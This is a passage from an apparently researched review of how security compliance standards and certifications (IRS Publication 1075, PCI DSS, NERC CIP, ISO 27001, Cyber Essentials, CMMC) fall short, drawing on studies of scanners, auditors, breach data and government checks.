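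Stevens and colleagues judged CIP 007-6 the strongest of the three standards, both qualitatively and quantitatively. It had the fewest issues, but it is also by far the shortest. Per 100 controls, it had about 27 issues, almost the same as Publication 1075 with 26, while PCI DSS had about 5. This rate depends partly on how finely a standard divides its requirements into separate controls, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the detail of PCI DSS explains its lower rate.

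Using a US Army matrix that combines probability with severity, the researchers rated most of the issues as moderate or low risk (60 each), 25 as high and 3 as extremely high.

### A trigger that nobody defined

In Publication 1075, the IRS required each agency to review its access control policy, which governs who may use which systems and data, every three years "(or if there is a significant change)", but it did not define "significant".

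Suppose two agencies each hire 200 temporary staff and let them open tax records from home. The first agency considers this a significant change, reviews its policy that month and finds that nothing in it would end the temporary staff's access when their contracts end. The second agency considers it routine seasonal hiring and waits for the scheduled review, which could be almost three years away. Both agencies comply, and an auditor with a checklist can confirm the date of the last review but has no basis for saying the second agency should have held one sooner.

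The researchers also objected that the rule did not identify a reviewer. On a literal reading, someone in the recruiting department with no security training could do the review. The objection is slightly unfair to the IRS, whose text put the duty on "the agency" and required the policy to cover roles and responsibilities. A sensible agency would probably have named a suitable person, but the rule did not require the reviewer to know anything about security.

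The researchers rated the issue a moderate risk, which seems about right, since the three-year limit at least guarantees an eventual review. Their general advice is to give every requirement a deadline or threshold and a responsible person. This advice is easy to apply to a repair deadline but harder to apply here, because any list of significant changes will leave some out, and an agency could cite the list to justify not reviewing the policy.

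### An exact rule that made passwords worse

The same edition of Publication 1075 required users to change their passwords at least every 90 days, or every 60 days for privileged accounts such as administrator accounts. The requirement was unambiguous, and an auditor could check it by looking at one setting.

The IRS rule requiring regular password changes was also bad for security. The researchers pointed out, citing NIST guidance from 2017 among other work, that people who have to keep learning new passwords tend to write them down near their desks. In their view, the IRS was forcing agencies into a worse decision than they might have made on their own. The agencies' practice matched the policy, and their implementations would not have diverged much. The rule didn't serve its purpose, and better auditing would only have made agencies apply a harmful rule more consistently.

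Part of the trouble was that the text was outdated. Section 9, which contained the password rule, accounted for about half of the issues in Publication 1075. The IRS had copied that section from older versions of a NIST catalogue of controls, which NIST had since updated twice.

Exact numbers caused problems elsewhere too. Publication 1075 required agencies to check every third piece of electronic media after destroying it, regardless of its capacity, so an agency could check two nearly empty flash drives and miss a disk with a million records. CIP 007-6 required grid operators to keep 90 days of event logs, although intruders can stay in a network for years before anyone notices.

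The expert on the grid standard, who had helped write many of NERC's security rules, confirmed the problem with the logs. Most grid devices can store only limited logs, and many owners don't want to connect a separate machine to collect them because it would give attackers another target and be another device for which NERC could fine the owner. NERC's fines can reach $1 million a day. The expert thought the fines encourage minimum effort, since an owner who takes extra precautions may discover a violation, report it and be fined anyway.

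### What the experts confirmed

The researchers asked the four experts to judge 49 of the 148 issues. An expert could confirm having seen an issue in practice, call it plausible, or reject it.

| Standard | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication 1075 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| CIP 007-6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 36 | 10 | 3 |

Nearly all the confirmations concern the tax and card standards. For the grid standard, the expert mostly agreed that a problem could happen without having seen it happen. The researchers favored the issues they considered most serious when choosing the 49, so the 73% confirmation rate may not hold for the other 99. Each standard had only one expert, except Publication 1075, which had two officials from New York City Cyber Command, the office that defends the city government's networks.

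Those two officials had administrator access and could look for the problems on a live network with about 150 users. They found that the city had often gone further than the IRS required. For instance, Publication 1075 required agencies to list their devices but not to compare the list against the devices that should be there, so an intruder's machine could be listed as legitimate. New York removed this danger with a system that alerted its security staff whenever a new device joined the network. A board also reviewed every request to change a system, including requests to install software.

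The officials gave similar reasons for their two rejections. Stevens and colleagues had rated the background check rules an extremely high risk because the rules did not specify which records to search. The officials answered that combining records from everywhere a person had lived or worked was standard practice. That may well be true, but the practice was not in the text, and the researchers reasonably reply that another agency might not follow it.

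This disagreement shows the limit of close reading, which can establish that an organization could comply and still be exposed, but not how many organizations are in that position. The grid expert had audited some facilities that went beyond the standard and others that followed it exactly as written, but nobody in the study counted either kind or traced a set of breaches back to the faulty passages. The experts on the tax and grid standards generally thought the problems less likely to occur than the researchers did, partly because the experts found it hard to ignore other protections they knew about. The grid expert noted that other standards in the same family cover some of the gaps in CIP 007-6.

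The study also has no comparison group. Publication 1075 might have 81 faults and still leave tax records much safer than they would be without it. The researchers looked only for harm, and they concede in their methods paper that a different team might have found different problems.

### What the standards bodies did

None of the three standards had a channel for reporting faults in its text, and none was open for comments during the study. The researchers contacted the IRS nine times over three months and received only automated replies. They also contacted the organizations that catalogue software vulnerabilities, arguing that a faulty requirement needs a patch just as faulty code does. Those organizations replied that they cover software, not compliance documents. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security were interested until the department's external affairs office told them to stop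 communicating with the researchers.

NIST was more receptive and offered to consider the findings in future revisions. It had already begun to remove ambiguity from its catalogue of controls and had acknowledged in a draft that mandated controls can introduce risks of their own. The grid expert promised to raise the findings when NERC next revised its standards, which could take years.

The PCI council's working group for version 4 was considering all the comments on ambiguous wording. The researchers also heard that the new version would fix what they saw as a serious gap in scope that let a business neglect the rest of its network as long as it protected the part holding card data. They understood that the standard would now apply to the whole network, but version 4.0.1 still lets a business use segmentation to take systems out of scope.

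The IRS revised Publication 1075 in November 2021 to require agencies to detect unauthorized devices automatically, which closes the gap in the device list. But it kept the 90-day limit on passwords. FedScoop's *IRS changes public password policies to match NIST guidance* reports that the first exemption came later and covered only websites that the public uses. Oregon's human services department had complained to Senator Ron Wyden's office that the IRS's rules were delaying improvements to its food-benefits website. Wyden's office said it contacted the IRS the same day, and the IRS then dropped the required periodic password changes for such sites.

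The IRS's draft of the next edition of *Publication 1075*, marked December 2026, removes password expiry for ordinary accounts, about nine years after the NIST guidance that the researchers cited. But a table in the draft still sets a maximum age of 90 days for passwords on mobile devices. The new edition will take effect six months after the IRS publishes it.

The draft still uses "significant change" without defining it. Agencies now have to designate an official to manage the access control policy, which partly answers the complaint about the missing reviewer. The 2016 edition required agencies to review the procedures for carrying out that policy every year. The draft extends this to every three years, or sooner "if there is a significant change", so the undefined phrase matters more than it did when the researchers objected to it.

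## Controlled tests of auditors and scanners

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested whether assessors reach the same verdict on the same evidence, which Stevens and colleagues did not. The assessors were PCI scanners, services that probe a merchant's website from outside. The researchers built an online shop, put known flaws into it and ordered scans from six commercial services.

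### A shop with 35 planted flaws

The shop ran on OpenCart, a popular free program for online stores, and used a dummy payment service. Six of its 35 flaws concerned stored data, such as unencrypted card numbers, which no outside scanner can detect. The other 29 were within the scope of a scan, and the researchers concluded from the PCI council's scanning guideline and the standard itself that a merchant had to fix 26 of them before passing. Those 26 included a database that anyone on the internet could reach, login pages that sent passwords unencrypted, and two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker type database commands into a web form and have the site run them.

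Each scanner first examined the shop with every flaw in place. The researchers then fixed only what that scanner required and ordered another scan, to find the fewest repairs that would earn a certificate. This design distinguishes flaws a scanner missed from those it reported but did not require the shop to fix.

| Scanner | Price | On the council's approved list | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws gone when the shop passed | Mandatory fixes reported but waived |
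|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 | 1 |
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The last column comes from the detailed results. It leaves out a firewall test, as do the researchers' totals for waived flaws. The researchers withheld the vendors' names because some contracts forbid customers from publishing test results. Scanners 1 and 4 have identical results because Scanner 4 uses Scanner 1's system.

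All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. Scanner 2 was the strictest, but it passed the shop with seven mandatory fixes outstanding, including the unencrypted logins and both SQL vulnerabilities. Scanner 3 passed it after three repairs. Price was a poor guide to strictness, since the $250 service required more repairs than the $2,995 one.

The researchers report both that none of the six scanners fully complied with the council's guideline and that five of the six did not comply. The first total includes failures to detect flaws. The second counts only scanners that found a disqualifying flaw and certified the shop anyway, which Scanner 2 never did. The five were not equally lax. Scanner 5's only such lapse was to excuse a server that revealed details about its software, while Scanner 6 noticed that an administration tool still had its default password and did not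 ask for a change.

This is a small sample from 2019. The researchers chose the six services by reputation and price. Some merchants use services that are not on the council's list, and two of the six were of this kind, so the evidence about approved scanning comes from four services that run on three systems.

### How much the wording explains

All six scanners found the open database. The guideline clearly requires scanners to mark this flaw as an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 did so. The other four listed it as minor or informational and passed the shop. Because the requirement was already clear, better wording would hardly have helped.

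The guideline is just as explicit about SQL injection, but here the council was demanding something that the tools of the time mostly could not do. None of the six scanners found either of the shop's two openings, though each sent it between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. This kind of flaw is hard to find from outside, and of four general website scanners that the researchers also ran, only one found one of the openings. Scanner 2's experimental module for detecting SQL injection raised a false alarm about the shop's currency menu, so the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to pass while the real openings stayed in place.

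Parts of the guideline are also loose. For example, scanners must be able to test web servers for "all known vulnerabilities and configuration issues", which no scanner could fully do. The experiment did not test a looser guideline for comparison, so it cannot show how much worse the results would have been with looser wording. But weak enforcement explains the clearest failures, and poor tools explain many of the others.

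Rahaman and colleagues did not test on-site audits, which would have required a partnership with an audit firm. An on-site auditor might well catch what a scanner misses, but the card brands generally require these audits only of merchants with millions of transactions a year. Smaller shops rely on scans and a self-assessment questionnaire. The researchers judged that a scanner could automatically verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the longest questionnaire for merchants. For the other 309, a small merchant's bank mostly has to trust the merchant's answers.

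### Live shops

The researchers scanned 1,203 websites that accepted payment cards to see whether real shops had similar flaws. They wrote their own tool, with 17 tests gentle enough to run on a working site. It found at least one disqualifying violation on 1,031 sites, or 86%.

That figure depends heavily on one debatable test. On 760 sites (63%), the tool found scripts loaded from another company's server without an integrity check, a fingerprint that lets a browser reject an altered script. The guideline, as the researchers summarize it, does not name this check. Under it, scanners should ask merchants to justify code from outside domains, not fail them automatically. The researchers counted a missing check as disqualifying because they scored its severity at 9.8 out of 10, and merchants must fix anything scored 4 or higher. Still, 520 sites had two or more disqualifying flaws, so at least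 43% would fail even without this test.

Some of the other flaws were serious. The tool found 59 sites (5%) with a database open to connections from the internet and 112 (9%) running an old version of a remote-access program that the researchers considered vulnerable. Another 169 (14%) did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection. No site had kept the default blank password for its database. When the researchers compared their tool with another scanner on 100 of the sites, they found only one false alarm from their own tool.

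The survey does not show who was at fault. Merchants need to show compliance to keep their bank accounts for card payments, so the researchers assumed, without confirming it, that most of these shops had passed a scan. Some banks may not have asked for the reports, or may not have read them.

### When the assessed party picks the assessor

A merchant chooses and pays for its own scanner. If the merchant only wants the certificate, a scanner that finds less is the better product, because it leads to fewer repairs and delays. *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007), an early news report on the PCI scheme, quotes Jeremiah Grossman, whose company was an approved scanning vendor, on customers who disputed his findings: "We sent them to another vendor we thought would pass them more easily." He did not want a customer to be hacked through a flaw his company had missed. Grossman had a commercial interest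 in looking strict, and the story is nearly two decades old, but it shows why an honest assessor's concern for its reputation may not protect anyone, since the customers he sent away presumably got their certificates elsewhere.

Vehicle inspections offer much better data on the same incentive. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 US facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This is a correlation, and the customers were drivers rather than companies. But the sample is large, and the result fits a theory the paper cites, in which a monopoly tester can be less corrupt than two competing ones.

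The threat of losing a license is supposed to keep assessors honest. Suppose, as an invented example, that a scanning company has 1,000 clients who each pay $300 a year, and that being strict would drive away 50 of them, costing it $15,000 a year. Losing its license would cost it all $300,000, so it does better to be strict if leniency carries more than a 5% yearly chance of losing the license. The threat can therefore work even when that chance is fairly low, but it has to be real.

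In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) doubted that the laboratories that evaluate banking equipment face a real threat of losing their licenses. In the scheme inspired by a 1970 US report, government experts inspected products. Later schemes let the manufacturer choose and pay a commercial laboratory. A government body still issues the certificate and can revoke a laboratory's license, but Murdoch and his colleagues knew of no case where this had happened. Laboratories that kept high standards complained of losing business.

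In one British case, the government certifier was never involved. A licensed laboratory evaluated the Ingenico i3300, a card terminal for shops, for the banks' trade body. The terminal was supposed to resist or detect any device added to record customers' PINs, but the researchers found that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried PINs unencrypted. The trade body called such terminals "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction that few shopkeepers would notice. The researchers were refused a copy of the report and could not find out which laboratory had done the work, which anyone would need to know to revoke its license.

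Secrecy also hurts bank customers who dispute card payments. Murdoch and colleagues, who have helped such customers, say that banks cite certification as evidence against the customers but often withhold the reports it is based on.

The PCI council has stronger powers over scanners, since it tests them before approval and keeps the list of approved scanners. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it routinely warns or removes scanners in response to feedback from their customers. Customer feedback is a weak check on leniency, though, because a merchant that passed too easily has little reason to complain. The council also said it keeps changing its test sites so scanners cannot learn the answers in advance.

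Going back to government inspectors would remove the conflict of interest but create a bottleneck. The old US reviews of computer systems took months each, which is partly why governments turned to commercial laboratories.

### A trial that changed who paid

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories must hire a private auditor to visit three times a year and measure their emissions against numerical limits. The trial changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked but kept the requirement the same, so it is an unusually clean test of whether better checking can reduce empty compliance without rewording the standard.

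Under the existing system, a company could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the independent readings. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably skipped the measurements and made up the numbers.

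The economists worked with the state regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work;
- engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning;
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges'.

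Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The new system lowered this share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some auditing companies worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from honest auditors choosing the new system.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, though less dramatically, by 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few very high readings in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping them lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

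The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It issued closure notices or ordered utilities cut off more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. So plants slightly over the limit had little reason to fear an honest audit.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for instance, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers. They also warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors. Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening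 third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a page from the economists' research network, J-PAL.

Some of this should carry over to security. A regulator could order a second scan of a random sample of certified shops and compare the results, much as the colleges did. Assigning auditors is harder when each one needs months to learn a client's systems, and the economists suggest longer assignments in such cases. But a repeat check exposes a bad auditor only if the requirement is exact enough to identify a wrong answer. This works for smoke measurements, which can contradict each other, but two assessors can disagree about whether a login check is "commensurate with the risk" without either having made a provable mistake.

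### Certificates that are hard to contradict

In *"Belt and suspenders" or "just red tape"?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues analyzed 11 smart home phone apps certified by ioXt, an industry alliance with its own security standard. They checked for ten common encryption mistakes and found 35 flaws across nine of the certified apps, compared with 22 flaws across eight of 11 similar uncertified apps. The samples are too small to show that certification makes no difference, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

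An app from Tuya, a large smart home company, built the name of a weak encryption mode by changing letters in the name of a strong one. The researchers took this as an attempt to evade checks. The three automated tools they tried did not detect it.

Despite all this, Mandal and colleagues could not firmly establish that any of the certified apps broke the ioXt standard. The standard requires cryptography "supported by appropriate industry or government recognized standards". A programmer who requests AES, a widely recognized cipher, without specifying a mode gets a weak one by default, but can still truthfully say that AES is a recognized standard. The tester may accept an app that does not request "excessive sensitive permissions", but the standard does not define "excessive". All 11 apps requested at least one sensitive permission that neither the app's description nor its privacy policy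 justified. The standard also has detailed rules for encrypting network traffic, but developers have to follow them only "where possible".

So the wording mattered more here than in the scanner test. In that test, Rahaman and colleagues could point to an open database and a rule that made it an automatic failure. An overseer who retested these apps would find flaws but struggle to prove that the laboratory had been wrong to pass them. Users know little about this. In a survey of 173 smart home device users, 90% thought that certified apps were more secure than uncertified ones.

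Even a strict evaluation against demanding requirements can leave out a part of the product that its security depends on. The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to guard their encryption keys, had the highest certificate available under a US government standard. It had layers of mesh and sensors to detect anyone who tried to open it. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled which keys a person could take out.

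Murdoch and colleagues explain how an insider could exploit this. The software let users export a strong 112-bit key only if it was encrypted under another 112-bit key. It also let them create weak 56-bit keys, which took about two days to crack in 2001. An insider could create two weak keys, crack both and join them into one 112-bit key, which the software accepted as strong. He could then export the bank's other keys under it and decrypt them all without touching the mesh.

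## Breach records and government checks of claimed compliance

The HIPAA Security Rule, a federal regulation, requires US hospitals to protect electronic patient records but lets them choose any measures that meet its goals "reasonably and appropriately". Two hospitals can therefore buy the same firewall to comply, but one may build its daily work around it while the other leaves it running with nobody reading the alerts. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) asked whether hospitals that don't build security technology into their daily work suffer more breaches. They combined records on more than 5,000 hospitals with data on 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013.

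### Two kinds of hospital

For each year, the researchers counted how many of up to ten security technologies each hospital had, such as antivirus software, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint readers. They had no data on how well the hospitals used these technologies.

They assumed that hospitals come in two hidden types. "Substantive" adopters integrate security into their routines, while "symbolic" adopters have it mostly for appearance, which is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. To find the types, they used a growth mixture model, a statistical method that looks for groups whose outcomes follow different paths over time. It worked in three steps:

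1. The model took each hospital's yearly record of breach or no breach and found the two curves that best fit the whole set.
2. It gave each hospital a probability of belonging to each curve.
3. The researchers tested which traits of a hospital went with which curve, and used sociological theory to decide what the curves meant.

One curve was roughly flat after 2006, while the other rose steeply, and the researchers labeled the hospitals on the steep curve symbolic. For hospitals with an average amount of security technology, the predicted yearly chance of a breach was 1.5 percentage points higher in the symbolic group in 2006, 9 points higher in 2009 and 38 points higher in 2013.

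Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be smaller, older, and religious or for-profit. They also tended to belong to smaller health systems and to adopt other technology more slowly. For-profit status mattered most, multiplying the odds of being in the group by about 83, although the margin of error runs from about 6 to more than 1,000. Teaching hospitals were more often in the other group, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

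The main weakness is circularity. The model derived the groups from the breach records, so unsurprisingly one group has more breaches. Only the hospitals' traits connect that group to symbolic adoption, and those traits fit other explanations just as well. A small, old hospital may take security seriously but still have outdated computers and too few staff.

The symbolic group must also be small. Only 121 of 5,882 hospitals, about 2%, had a breach in 2013. If symbolic adopters had at least a 38% chance of a breach that year, there were at most about 320 of them, because a larger group would be expected to produce more breaches than occurred at all hospitals. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the result is less likely to describe how hospitals in general comply.

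The way the researchers counted breaches may have helped create the group. When a health system had a breach, they counted it for every member hospital, reasoning that most systems share an index of patients. They found 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study that did not count this way found 234. Breaches at a few unlucky hospital chains could therefore make many hospitals look badly run.

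Angst and colleagues conclude that security technology works better for substantive adopters, but their estimates support this only weakly. Each additional technology was associated with a yearly rise in the log-odds of a breach (a way of expressing its probability) of 0.06 among symbolic adopters and 0.02 among substantive ones, so neither estimate shows technology reducing breaches. The standard errors are 0.03 and 0.01, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

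Across all hospitals, more security technology was associated with more breaches. The result was much the same when the researchers compared technology in one year with breaches in another, which suggests that hospitals buying defenses after a breach doesn't fully explain it. They suggest that hackers may target hospitals that advertise their defenses or seem to have more to protect. Better monitoring could also reveal breaches that other hospitals miss. The researchers cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is ever discovered.

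### Israeli firms and a government directive

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues found the same puzzle in their data but dealt with it better. Israel's statistics bureau surveyed private businesses with more than 10 employees in 2020 and 2021. Answering was compulsory, and 81% of the 2,500 businesses replied. The researchers studied the 993 respondents that knew about a cybersecurity directive the government had issued in June 2017.

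The survey listed 20 controls, and the average firm had 15. The economists picked out six as basic: a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that the manufacturer still supports, and encryption. In a simple comparison that adjusted for size, industry and internet use, firms with all six were about 10 percentage points more likely to have handled a cyber incident in the past year.

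Some of these firms had probably installed the controls because of an incident. To get around this, the economists needed an instrumental variable, something that led some firms to adopt more controls but had no other connection with incidents. A lottery for free security software would be ideal, because only luck would determine which firms won. The economists instead used whether a firm said in a survey that it had fully implemented the 2017 directive, which came out well before the incidents.

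After the same adjustments, firms that said yes were about 15 percentage points more likely to have all six basic controls and about 6 points less likely to have handled an incident. If the controls explain that whole difference in incidents, a 15-point rise in adoption lowers the incident rate by 6 points, so going from no adoption to full adoption would lower it by about 38 points. For the riskiest firms, which were large and used cloud services and online sales, the estimated chance of an incident fell from 80% to 42%.

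The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. Claims to have implemented the directive also weren't randomly assigned across firms. The document is more than 140 pages long, and the economists don't assume that firms claiming to have implemented it had followed all of it. They treat the claim as a sign of vigilance and argue that vigilance affects incidents only by leading firms to adopt controls.

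Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The table shows the share of firms that handled an incident.

| Controls in place | Fully implemented the directive | Partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| All six basic controls | 47% | 65% |
| Fewer than six | 38% | 41% |

Firms in the first row had the same six controls, yet those that had implemented the directive handled far fewer incidents. Gandal and colleagues attribute this to timing, since the other firms may have added their controls after an attack. But vigilant firms may also use the same controls better, such as by configuring them properly and responding to warnings. If so, the 38 points partly reflect how well firms used their controls, which is similar to the difference between substantive and symbolic adoption that Angst and colleagues were looking for. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

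The economists also acknowledge that some firms may have implemented the directive because of an incident. If so, they calculate that the true benefit would be larger than their estimate. They had to count attempted attacks as incidents, and only about a tenth of the firms that handled an incident reported any harm.

Even so, this is better evidence that ordinary controls help than the hospital study is. The economists also cite a 2014 study by Kwon and Johnson, which found that hospitals investing in security before a breach were less likely to have a later one. But neither result shows whether a customer should trust a certificate.

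### ISO 27001 research

Although ISO/IEC 27001 has existed since 2005, few researchers have compared breaches at certified and uncertified organizations. Podrecca's doctoral thesis, *ISO/IEC 27001* (2023), reviewed the research on the standard. Only 26% of the studies mentioned outcomes of certification, and about half of those offered evidence. The evidence for lower risk came from case studies and expert opinion.

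Several of the studies with larger samples look at share prices. An event study compares a company's share price around an announcement with the price expected from the wider market. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* (Deane and colleagues, 2019) did this for 111 certification announcements and found a positive reaction. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026) calls the overall findings mixed. It cites two smaller studies, of 32 and 25 companies, that found no benefit, and Podrecca's study of 143 US companies, which found gains in profitability and labor productivity. According to Gandal and colleagues, *The stock market impact of information security* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) found a negative reaction to ISO 27001 certification.

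Even if these studies agreed, they would not show whether certification prevents breaches, because investors may welcome a certificate that wins contracts or dislike it because it costs money.

Mirtsch (2023), in *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, asked 180 German organizations about incidents. In her table, 16 of the 53 that had adopted the standard (30%) reported one, compared with 44 of all respondents (24%), or 22% if adopters are excluded. She writes that adopters had fewer breaches, which contradicts the table.

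This does not mean the standard causes breaches. Mirtsch's question covered past incidents in general, so some may have happened before the organization adopted the standard. Adopters were also more often very large organizations, and 21% of them left the question blank, compared with 11% of all respondents.

Other comparisons are no more encouraging. *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security*, a 2025 analysis of Canadian businesses, covers cyber certification in general. Certified firms were 1.4 percentage points more likely to report an incident, a difference well within the range of chance. A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, summarized by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, looked at technical security instead of incidents. It predicted that ISO 27001 certification would help small operators, gave an unclear result for medium-sized ones, and indicated a negative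 effect for large ones. A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organizations among 40 major breaches, but a sample made up only of breaches cannot show how often either group gets breached. If 10 of the 40 were certified, for example, certified organizations would be overrepresented if 5% of similar organizations had certificates, but underrepresented if 50% did.

None of this work soundly links ISO 27001 certification to fewer incidents, but it does not show that certification fails either. Breaches are fairly rare and organizations often hide or miss them, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect in samples this small.

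There is even less research on decoupled adoption. Podrecca notes that it is a key topic in research on other standards, but found few studies of it for ISO 27001. Some mention "cosmetic" adoption or companies that put in as little effort as possible, but don't establish how common this is.

Mirtsch's survey compares organizations that have a certificate with those that follow the standard without one. On a five-point scale, certified organizations rated the reduction in breach risk at 3.8 and uncertified ones at 4.1, a difference that could be chance. The certified group reported clearly larger gains in reputation (3.4 against 2.5) and sales (2.8 against 1.8). Only about 40 organizations answered these questions, and they were rating themselves. But the pattern is what one would expect if any protection comes from the management system and the certificate mainly helps with reputation and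 sales.

### Cyber Essentials and the selection problem

A certificate for a few named controls should be easier to evaluate. Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, covers firewalls, secure configuration, software updates, user access control, and malware protection. At the basic level, an organization answers a questionnaire that an outside body reviews. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical testing.

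*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reviews 200 breaches and concludes that the controls would have completely mitigated 131 of them, or about 66%. It also concludes that the controls could have stopped the examined ransomware attacks at an early stage, and recommends adding recovery measures such as backups to the scheme.

This is a good argument that the scheme requires sensible controls, but it is weaker evidence about certified organizations, because it holds only where the controls are in place and working on every machine that matters. For example, an organization that certifies in January and stops installing updates in March keeps its certificate for the rest of the year.

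The UK government promotes the scheme with a more striking statistic, that organizations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. This statistic does concern real losses, but it is open to selection bias because organizations choose whether to certify, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that affect their claims.

To see how large the bias can be, suppose that the certificate has no effect at all. Half of all businesses are careful and have a 5% chance of making a claim each year, while the other half are careless and have a 15% chance. Careful businesses are more likely to want a certificate, so they make up 80% of the certified group and 20% of the uncertified group. The claim rates are then:

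- certified: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%
- uncertified: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%

Certified businesses make 46% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. The selection behind that gap would have to be much stronger to produce a 92% difference by itself, so the controls probably explain part of the larger difference. Estimating how much would require knowing the size, industry and insurance terms of the businesses in each group.

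Selection can also make a certificate look less effective than it is. Businesses need Cyber Essentials to bid for some UK government contracts, particularly those that involve sensitive information, which may attract attackers. Large companies with valuable data may also be more likely to seek ISO 27001 certification, which could explain some of that standard's disappointing results. Adjusting for size and industry helps, but researchers can't easily adjust for how careful a company's managers are.

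A government that introduces a certification requirement for contracts above a certain value could get better evidence by comparing businesses just above the threshold with those just below it. It could also phase the requirement in by lottery, as the economists in Gujarat did with their new audit system, and count incidents among businesses that are and aren't yet covered.

### Defense contractors who graded themselves

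Someone has to inspect an organization to find out whether it had the controls it claimed, because breach records can't show this. The US defense industry is unusually well suited to such checks because contractors give themselves a numerical score that an outsider can recalculate.

Contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified government information have to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, whose second revision contains 110 security requirements. Some are fairly exact, such as the one for multi-factor authentication, but others leave details to the contractor, such as how often to assess risks when the requirement says only "periodically". A contractor starts with 110 points, subtracts one, three or five for most unmet requirements, and reports the result to the Pentagon. Scores can be as low as −203.

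The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors had not consistently implemented the required controls. The weaknesses included missing multi-factor authentication and weak passwords, which are hard to blame on vague wording in the requirements.

According to the US Justice Department, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but an outside consultant told it in July 2022 that its score was actually −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena, and it agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. A gap of 246 points is too large to come from honest disagreement over what "periodically" means, which might account for a few points. The case became public because something had gone badly wrong, so it is weak evidence about the typical contractor.

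The Pentagon designed its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check such claims. Phase I, which began in November 2025, relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase II would have required many contractors to obtain third-party certification starting 10 November 2026. But on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon halted Phase II and announced a 60-day review, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. The Pentagon kept the self-assessments. The suspension was still in place at the end of August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

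The Pentagon suspended CMMC Phase II requirements after complaints about the burden on small contractors, according to Singsit (2026) in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*. There was also a shortage of commercial assessors. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, experts told Host (2026) that the program had only around 100 and needed thousands to reduce waiting times and fees.

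*US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that self-assessed CMMC scores reached a record high even as contractors doubted their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two August surveys, from Kiteworks and CyberSheath, in which contractors' confidence had grown faster than their ability to prove compliance. Both companies sell compliance products or services, so they benefit when contractors worry. The higher scores could reflect real work in preparation for Phase II, more generous grading, or both.

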